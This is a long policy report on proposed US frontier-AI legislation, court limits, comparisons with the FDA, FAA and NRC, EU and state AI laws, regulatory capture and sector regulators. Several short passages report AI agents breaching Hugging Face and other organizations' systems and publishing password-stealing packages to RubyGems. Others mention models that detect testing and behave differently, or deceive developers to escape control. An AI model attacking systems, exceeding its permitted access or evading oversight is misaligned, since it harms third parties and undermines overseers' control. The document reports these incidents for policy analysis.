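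Critics of licensing argue that large developers gain from rules their rivals can't afford. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.5% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue and 50% at one with $100 million. The larger company could afford this and might end up with fewer competitors.

Tiers reduce this problem. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a startup would not need an annual audit until it had spent $1 billion on AI, and only the largest companies would need a verification organization. But smaller companies would then get less scrutiny even if their models were just as dangerous. Licensing is harder to adapt this way. A startup with one product has to keep paying its staff while it waits for approval, whereas a large company can keep selling its older models.

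Large developers can also benefit from weak rules. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Anthropic agreed to revise it after a backlash from safety advocates (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Hashim worried most that passing a weak law would use up Congress's interest in the subject and prevent a stronger one later. If so, companies might welcome regulation even when it gives them no advantage over smaller rivals.

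### The fight over state laws

A federal AI law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which bars them. The Trump administration tried and failed twice in 2025 to get Congress to preempt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a compromise in a draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the bill would have required transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In return, it would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the bill would also have required large developers to be audited twice a year and shielded the auditors from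 liability.

Obernolte and Trahan argue for a single set of rules in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for Cato, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law would help only if it replaced state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so 50 different tests would be a burden. But the argument is weaker when state laws are similar, because a company can then build its one model to meet the strictest, and the largest developers can easily afford the lawyers.

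The draft met opposition at once. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good. If federal rules are weak and states can't add to them, people may end up less protected than before.

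The sponsors narrowed the ban when they introduced FRONTIER in July. The narrower ban would still have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks, and it was aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. States would have kept their powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. This change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, also praised it in a statement archived by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, however, ARI objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

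In September, Senate negotiators were still working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, none of the three leading proposals would displace stronger state laws. This removes safety groups' main objection, but also what many companies and Republicans wanted in exchange for new rules. Obernolte has not formally sponsored the revised FRONTIER, though Trahan says they are still talking.

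### What the courts would allow

The administration's legal authority to restrict models is uncertain. In an August letter, senators asked which powers it intended to use, and how applying export controls to foreign nationals inside the United States would fit existing law and Executive Order 14409 (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

A permanent licensing system would need a clear statute because of the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. Licensing frontier AI would very likely be such a matter. If an agency based a licensing system on export control law or the Defense Production Act, judges might doubt that Congress meant to grant that power in laws about foreign trade and military supplies.

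Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous laws. Congress therefore needs to be explicit about any unusual power, as SAFE is when it allows CAISI to limit the growth of capabilities. If a law simply told a regulator to keep AI safe, companies could challenge almost every controversial order as something Congress never approved.

Even a clear statute has to comply with the First Amendment. If publishing a model counts as speech, a licensing rule is a "prior restraint", which courts treat with more suspicion than punishment after the fact. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said officials who review speech in advance must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and allow a prompt ruling by a judge. The July version of FRONTIER has similar protections for companies that receive emergency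 orders. A licensing law with no deadline for decisions would be much easier to challenge in court.

Courts may give the government more room to regulate software than films. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. Congress could use the same argument to defend a rule about a model's ability to hack or help make weapons, but not a rule about the political opinions a chatbot expresses.

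Reporting duties also carry some legal risk, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually accept requirements to disclose plain facts about a product. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. Courts would probably uphold a duty to publish test results more readily than a duty to discuss a model's effects on society.

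### Prospects and public opinion

None of the bills is close to becoming law. The July version of FRONTIER was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, since most of the sponsors are Democrats. But President Trump opposes AI legislation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

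Any bill will therefore need many Republican votes. FRONTIER had three sponsors from each party in July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Maloy is now the only Republican formally behind any of the three leading proposals. Hawley, also a Republican, has pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on his bill with Blumenthal, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

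Supporters of regulation also have to agree on one bill. Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Sen. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own six-principle framework in October (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*). Schiff wants independent monitors inside AI companies and wrote in September that he was glad the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The companies' support will help less if each asks for a different law.

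Polls suggest that the public wants more regulation. A recent poll for Transformer, where Hashim and colleagues write, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 58% of American adults worried more that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. Gallup found the same year that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

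These poll questions are too general to show which model people prefer. Someone who wants AI to slow down might favor a licensing agency, stricter liability or state control, and few voters have had reason to compare them. The polls also don't show how many people would change their vote over the issue, which probably matters more to a member of Congress than the size of the polled majority.

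## How well have specialized regulators worked?

Both sides of the debate over an AI regulator cite older agencies as evidence. Supporters point to how rarely airliners crash, and opponents point to nuclear plants that were never built. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as examples of how the government might approve frontier models. But frontier models, unlike drugs and aircraft, have no fixed design or defined use. The EU, California and New York have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. These laws are a closer match, but they have a very short record.

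### Medicines: the FDA

A drug company first tests a new medicine in the laboratory and on animals. It then asks the FDA for permission to test on people, and can begin if the agency doesn't object within 30 days. A few dozen volunteers usually take the drug first, then a few hundred patients, then a few thousand. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. The FDA aims to finish its final review in about ten months, or six for priority drugs.

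The agency's most famous success was with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better safety data and never approved the drug, so the United States had few cases. One of the agency's worst failures was Vioxx, a painkiller it approved in 1999. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

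Delay also causes deaths, but these are harder to count. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after Congress tightened the rules in 1962, though critics replied that the decline had begun earlier. Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took away at most 56,000 years, so even the low estimate of the gain is 2.5 times the loss.

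But the deadlines did some harm. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons. De Mooy's proposal to let developers release a model if the government doesn't finish its review in time would put AI reviewers under similar pressure, so it would be risky without enough staff.

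How strict a drug regulator should be also depends on how severe the disease is. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated that for pancreatic cancer, the FDA should tolerate about a 25% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, ten times its usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which kills far fewer of the people who have it, they found the usual standard slightly too lenient. An AI regulator could likewise demand much stronger evidence about a model's ability to help make a pathogen than about its ability to write bad code.

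The FDA's control over market access carries over to AI better than its other features. The AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that the FDA is powerful because a company can't sell a drug without its approval, whereas the largest technology companies can treat a fine as a minor expense. Testing in stages also carries over, and Anthropic did something similar when it gave its Mythos model to selected organizations first.

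OpenAI says it never intended to release the internal model mainly responsible for the July breach of Hugging Face, so requiring approval only at the point of sale would have missed it. The FDA's check before human trials is therefore a better template for AI than its final approval, because the earlier check comes before the product can hurt anyone outside the laboratory.

Drug trials themselves are much harder to copy for AI. If a side effect appears in none of 3,000 patients, researchers can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. This inference works because future patients will resemble the people in the trial and mostly take the drug for the same illness. People use an AI model for many different purposes, and although a developer can test it on a million prompts in a day, a criminal will look for a request that nobody tested.

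### Aircraft: the FAA

American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. During that time, the FAA let manufacturers do much of the checking of new aircraft. It has too few engineers to examine every part of a plane, so it authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to certify work on its behalf. In the late 2010s, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and roughly 40 FAA staff oversaw them.

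Specialized regulation can go wrong, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down if a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful. The company later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decide what training pilots need.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 people. The FAA then grounded the fleet for 20 months.

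Delegation can work, since the same system had certified most of the planes that flew safely for years. But the people checking the Boeing 737 MAX worked for the company that wanted to sell it, and the FAA knew too little to notice what they had missed. Congress gave the agency more control over these employees in 2020.

An AI regulator would have to delegate too, because most of the experts work for developers. The verification organizations in MONITOR and FRONTIER would at least be separate companies, although developers would still pay them. The regulator would also need a rule about changes made after a safety assessment. MCAS became dangerous partly because Boeing altered it after early assessments, and AI developers adjust their models all the time. The regulator could require developers to report any change that gives a model new tools or makes it noticeably better at hacking, since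 retesting after every adjustment would be unworkable.

AI regulators could also adopt aviation's approach to accidents. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and can criticize the FAA. Pilots who report their own mistakes get some protection from penalties, so the industry learns about near misses that might otherwise stay secret.

The engineering behind aircraft safety doesn't carry over to AI. A manufacturer can bend a wing until it breaks and show that it withstands 150% of the greatest load it should ever meet. Nobody knows how to calculate a similar safety margin for a model's behavior, and a model, unlike an aircraft, can detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

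### Nuclear power: the NRC

American reactors became much safer and more reliable under the NRC. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the commission tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from less than 60% of their maximum to nearly 90%. No American commercial reactor is known to have killed a member of the public with radiation. The safety institute that the industry founded after the accident deserves part of the credit.

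Critics say the regulation that produced this safety also stopped the industry from growing. The NRC opened in 1975, but no reactor that it licensed from start to finish began operating until 2023. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million getting its first design certified. The commission charges applicants about $300 per hour of staff time, so it has little financial reason to hurry.

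But other causes probably mattered at least as much. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and utilities were canceling orders well before Three Mile Island. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase.

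In a recent example, the NRC took about four years to approve two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which is slow. The builders then finished seven years late, and the cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion, mostly because of construction and contractor problems. Regulation made nuclear power more expensive, but Winter and Bullock seem to blame it too much for deaths from air pollution.

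The NRC requires one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, and Mark and Scher think this two-step licensing could carry over to AI. Developers might have to install protections against a model's theft or escape before using it, much as a reactor needs safety systems before it starts. The NRC also stations inspectors at every plant and normally moves them after seven years at most, so they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. SAFE's government evaluators could follow the same rule.

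Nuclear licensing timescales would not suit AI. A four-year review is tolerable for a reactor that may run for 60 years, but a frontier model would be obsolete before the review ended. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on new reactors within 18 months, but even that would be far too slow for AI. The NRC can also estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, whereas AI systems have no comparable components.

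### The EU's rules for frontier models

The EU has the most powerful regulator of frontier AI outside China. Its AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if it passes the 10²⁵ threshold. Companies have to test these models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model, but it doesn't need approval to release one.

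A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the company behind Grok signed only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law. They can expect more requests for information, which gives them a small reason to join.

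Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes increasingly severe measures. The office can demand documents, then test a model or send independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary. It can then order a company to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which for Alphabet would be more than €9 billion.

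In the spring, the Commission wanted access to Mythos but had no legal power to compel Anthropic to provide it, and the company turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Companies generally still have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

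So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers of the riskiest models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In September a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes as the first such threat made in connection with specific incidents.

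The EU AI Office has put its toughest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. According to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the office found the information the companies had volunteered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. No fine or order to withdraw a model has been announced.

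Four months is too short a time to call this weak. The Commission fined no one in the first year of the Digital Services Act, its law for large online platforms, but Christoph thinks its early investigations made companies take that law more seriously. Enforcement against American companies also provokes political opposition. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

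### Gaps in incident reporting

A regulator can't investigate an incident it never hears about. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains why the EU's reporting duty is weaker than it looks. The act defines a "serious incident" as one involving death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote this definition for finished AI products, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, it wouldn't cover the Hugging Face breach, in which about 700 AI agents helped attack another company but damaged nothing physical.

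The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding on its own. It's also uncertain whether the act covers a model that a company has never put on the European market. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, perhaps because it involved a released model as well as the internal one. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords.

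Accounts conflict over how the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach. EU officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to a wire story carried by Euronext. But Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

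The Institute for Law & AI wants the AI Office to confirm that companies must report attacks by their models, and to consider offering companies protection from sanctions if they report, as in aviation. That protection would make sense for near misses. If it also covered serious negligence, a company could avoid a fine just by reporting promptly.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects whistleblowers. It doesn't set a minimum safety standard, so a company with a vague framework has less to comply with than one that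 makes detailed promises.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
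|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can the regulator withdraw a model? | Yes | No | No |
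| Use so far | Information requests to more than 30 companies | No announced penalty | Not yet in force |

For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. The state laws therefore depend mostly on publicity and on companies not wanting a court to find that they broke the law.

SB 53 has already led to one public accusation. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows that promises a company writes for itself are hard to enforce.

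California's reporting rules have even larger gaps than the EU's. Companies must report three of the four kinds of incident only after physical harm has occurred, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer might not have to tell the state. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the developer judges that this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". After the Hugging Face breach, California's governor ordered officials to recommend a better definition.

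### Evidence of capture

Most writing on regulatory capture in AI is about what might happen, and there is little direct evidence. Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. Their main worry was that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Because the interviews record experts' impressions, they can't establish how often a company changed a decision.

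Lobbying records have a similar limit. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 648 companies lobbying on AI in 2024, up from 458 a year earlier. Many were probably customers of AI companies and wanted different things. In Europe, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that developers had special workshops with the people drafting the Code of Practice. Some special access was hard to avoid because the drafters needed to know how developers test their models.

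Studies of older regulators give better measures of how future jobs affect regulators' behavior. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Bien and Prasad (2016) found that 15 of 26 cancer-drug reviewers who left the FDA went on to work for or advise the drug industry. But the revolving door doesn't always make regulators lenient. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had tended to be tougher in enforcement, perhaps because being tough demonstrated their skills.

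Industry can also capture a regulator through its funding. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports to companies on whether it has met its deadlines. An AI regulator could take money from developers with less risk of capture if Congress set the levy by law, so that officials did not have to negotiate it with the companies they oversee.

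### Hiring from the companies it oversees

The EU's AI Office has strong powers but very few staff. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team. That is a little over two people for each company that received a request in August. The NRC has more than 25 employees for every American reactor, though some work on other things, such as nuclear waste. The European Commission has proposed 38 more posts at the AI Office, subject to the 2027 budget. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

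With so few staff, the office depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. Uuk reports that Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself. The US government has the same weakness, and Egan, Michaels and Withers recommend in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that CAISI get enough money to become the government's technical center.

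Pay is the most obvious obstacle. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Congress already lets some financial regulators exceed the federal scale and could let an AI regulator do the same, but its pay would never match OpenAI's.

A regulator can still recruit some very good people who care about the work. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with advertised salaries of up to about £145,000. But it mainly tests models and does research, and it has no power to punish anyone. A job reading compliance documents might attract fewer such people.

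Rules against conflicts of interest make hiring even harder. Federal officials generally can't work on matters that affect a company they own shares in, so a researcher from a leading developer might have to sell a large amount of stock or stay away from that developer's models. If the company is private, the shares can be difficult to sell quickly. A two-year ban on returning to the industry would reduce the risk of favoritism, but it would also put off researchers who see government as a short break from a career in AI. With only five leading developers, barring staff from matters involving their former employers would leave the regulator short of experts on the models it most needs to understand.

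## Can existing agencies handle AI within their own fields?

Under the sector agencies model, existing regulators oversee AI using the statutes they already enforce, perhaps with technical help from a central office. Hiring would be easier without a new agency to build, but every existing agency would need some AI experts of its own, and they would compete for the same few people.

### Google's case against a "Department of AI"

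Google made the best-known argument for this model in June 2023, in response to a Commerce Department request for advice on AI accountability. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted a new national agency that would license developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?*. Google instead proposed a "hub-and-spoke approach", as Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* reports. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would be the hub, giving technical guidance to the sector regulators, the spokes, which would oversee how people use AI.

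Google argued that existing agencies should regulate AI because they know their own fields best. Newsio (2023) quotes its view that AI will raise "unique issues" in finance, health care and other regulated fields. Critics of a single agency added that it would either have too many industries to cover or write rules too general to suit any of them. The proposal also suited Google, which wouldn't have needed a license to release its next model.

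The Washington Examiner objects that NIST can't enforce anything. That is a serious problem for any danger that falls outside every regulator's field, but less of one in fields such as medicine, where the FDA can do the enforcing.

Agencies' fields can also overlap. Nabil (2025), in *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI investment adviser that handles personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two federal financial regulators and state officials might all claim authority over it. Nabil supports the sector model but thinks Congress would need to give it a statutory basis, with shared principles and a way to coordinate the agencies. Needing legislation would make the model slower to set up than its supporters usually suggest.

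### AI in medicine

The FDA has the longest record of regulating AI. In April 2018 it authorized IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs and decides, without a doctor, whether to refer the patient. In a trial of 900 patients, the software correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. The sector model works best in cases like this, where the software has one job and the agency knows how to measure its performance.

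By September 2026 the FDA's list had 1,614 AI devices, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). None used generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. When the list had 1,247 devices, FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96% had come through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker of the first generative device would have no authorized generative device to compare it with.

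The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on August 18 about how it might regulate such devices. It would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much damage a wrong answer could do. A tool that explains a medical term would rank low on both, and one that changes insulin doses by itself would rank high. Because nobody can test every question a patient might ask, the agency suggested assessing these devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, with exams and supervision. It also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitored the device closely afterward.

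None of this is binding. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA began its work on AI devices in general with a similar paper in 2019 and published the main guidance years later. Formal policy on generative AI could take months or years. ChatGPT didn't exist in 2019, so an agency that knows its field well can still be slow to deal with a new kind of product.

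Patients use chatbots that the FDA doesn't regulate. The law defines a medical device by its intended use, so a general chatbot can answer a question about chest pain without being a medical device, as long as its developer doesn't offer it for medical purposes. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used large language models said they had used one for mental health. It also quotes a lawyer who says most generative tools in health care are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". The FDA's caution has kept weak generative devices off the market, but it may have pushed patients toward products that nobody has checked.

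### Fraud, hiring and finance

Outside medicine, agencies mostly act after something has gone wrong. Brookings describes how the Biden administration brought four of them together in 2023 to apply existing statutes to old abuses, such as scams and discrimination, that AI makes easier. These are some of the results, before and since:

| Date | Agency | Conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | FTC | The photo app Everalbum misled users about its use of facial recognition | The company had to delete the models it had trained on their photos |
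| August 2023 | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | iTutorGroup's software rejected older job applicants automatically | $365,000 for the applicants |
| December 2023 | FTC | Rite Aid's facial recognition wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | A five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance |
| March 2024 | Securities and Exchange Commission | Two investment advisers exaggerated their use of AI | $400,000 in penalties |
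| August 2026 | FTC | Cox Media Group and two other firms falsely advertised an AI marketing service | $930,000 in payments |

The last of these comes from the FTC (2026). The cases required no new law and little knowledge of how AI works, because a company that lies about a chatbot is deceiving people just as it would be if it lied about a vitamin pill.

These sums are tiny for a frontier AI developer. One with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $930,000 about every 49 minutes. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive act, though it can fine one that later breaks an FTC order. Everalbum's punishment matters more to large developers because losing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars would hurt them far more than the payments in the table. But the FTC issued that order because the company had misled people about their photos, not because it had judged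 the models themselves unsafe.

### How enforcement has changed since 2025

The statutes have barely changed under President Trump, but the agencies now use them for different purposes. This is a weakness of relying on sector agencies, since a company may face quite different rules after an election even if Congress does nothing.

Federal agencies have become less likely to bring discrimination cases over AI. A hiring tool that learned from past decisions may reject too many older applicants without anyone intending it. To challenge such a tool, an agency usually has to argue "disparate impact", meaning that a practice can be illegal because of its effects. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to make these cases a low priority, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. The iTutorGroup case could still go ahead today because somebody deliberately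 programmed the age limits. Unintended bias is harder to spot, and applicants now have to challenge it mostly on their own.

The administration also told the FTC to review its earlier AI cases for any that burdened innovation. In December 2025 the agency canceled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FDA relaxed its guidance on wearable devices and AI decision tools in January 2026, according to Foley & Lardner (2026). The FDA says that makers of certain digital health devices in a new pilot program can ask it not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorization while they collect patient data.

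The FTC wants to do more than before in one area, the accuracy of AI outputs. An executive order in December 2025 directed it to explain how consumer law applies when states make developers alter "truthful outputs", and the FTC (2026) responded in July 2026 with a proposed policy statement. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that users expect accurate answers, so a company that secretly trains a model to serve an ideological aim is deceiving them. Honest mistakes caused by the technology's limits wouldn't count as deception. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides state laws that require such deception, and its main example is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

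The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the statement. EFF (2026) argues that the statement would violate the First Amendment by letting officials judge which answers are accurate enough, and that it exceeds the agency's powers. Steptoe, a law firm, points out that the proposal extends deception law from what companies say about their products to how they design their models. If courts accepted this extension, a later FTC could use the same theory against a developer that promised a safe model but trained an unsafe one.

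The FTC has also scrutinized the industry. In September 2025 it voted 3–0 to order seven companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. In October 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

### Britain and India

The United Kingdom has tried this approach most fully. In March 2023 its government gave regulators five principles without legal force: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. It also planned central teams to watch for risks that cross sectors. In February 2024 it asked leading regulators to publish their plans and promised them £10 million to build expertise. It had already set aside ten times as much, £100 million, for the team that became the AI Security Institute, which works on understanding the AI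 models themselves.

Some regulators have used their powers well. In October 2023 the data protection regulator warned Snap that it might have to stop offering its chatbot because the company had not properly assessed the risks to children's privacy. Snap did a more thorough assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty. The medicines regulator now lets companies test AI devices under its supervision, and the financial regulator has a similar program for banks. But the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, found in 2023 that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, were unregulated or only partly regulated.

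In January 2026, Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real people. Ofcom could investigate X because the Online Safety Act covers social networks. The same model could produce the same images on the separate Grok service, but Ofcom said that the way the act treats chatbots left it unable to investigate the making of illegal images there.

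British ministers have accepted for some time that the approach has a gap. The Conservative government, which designed it, said in 2024 that the most capable general-purpose systems would eventually need binding rules. After winning the election, Labour promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but it hadn't published a bill by the start of 2026.

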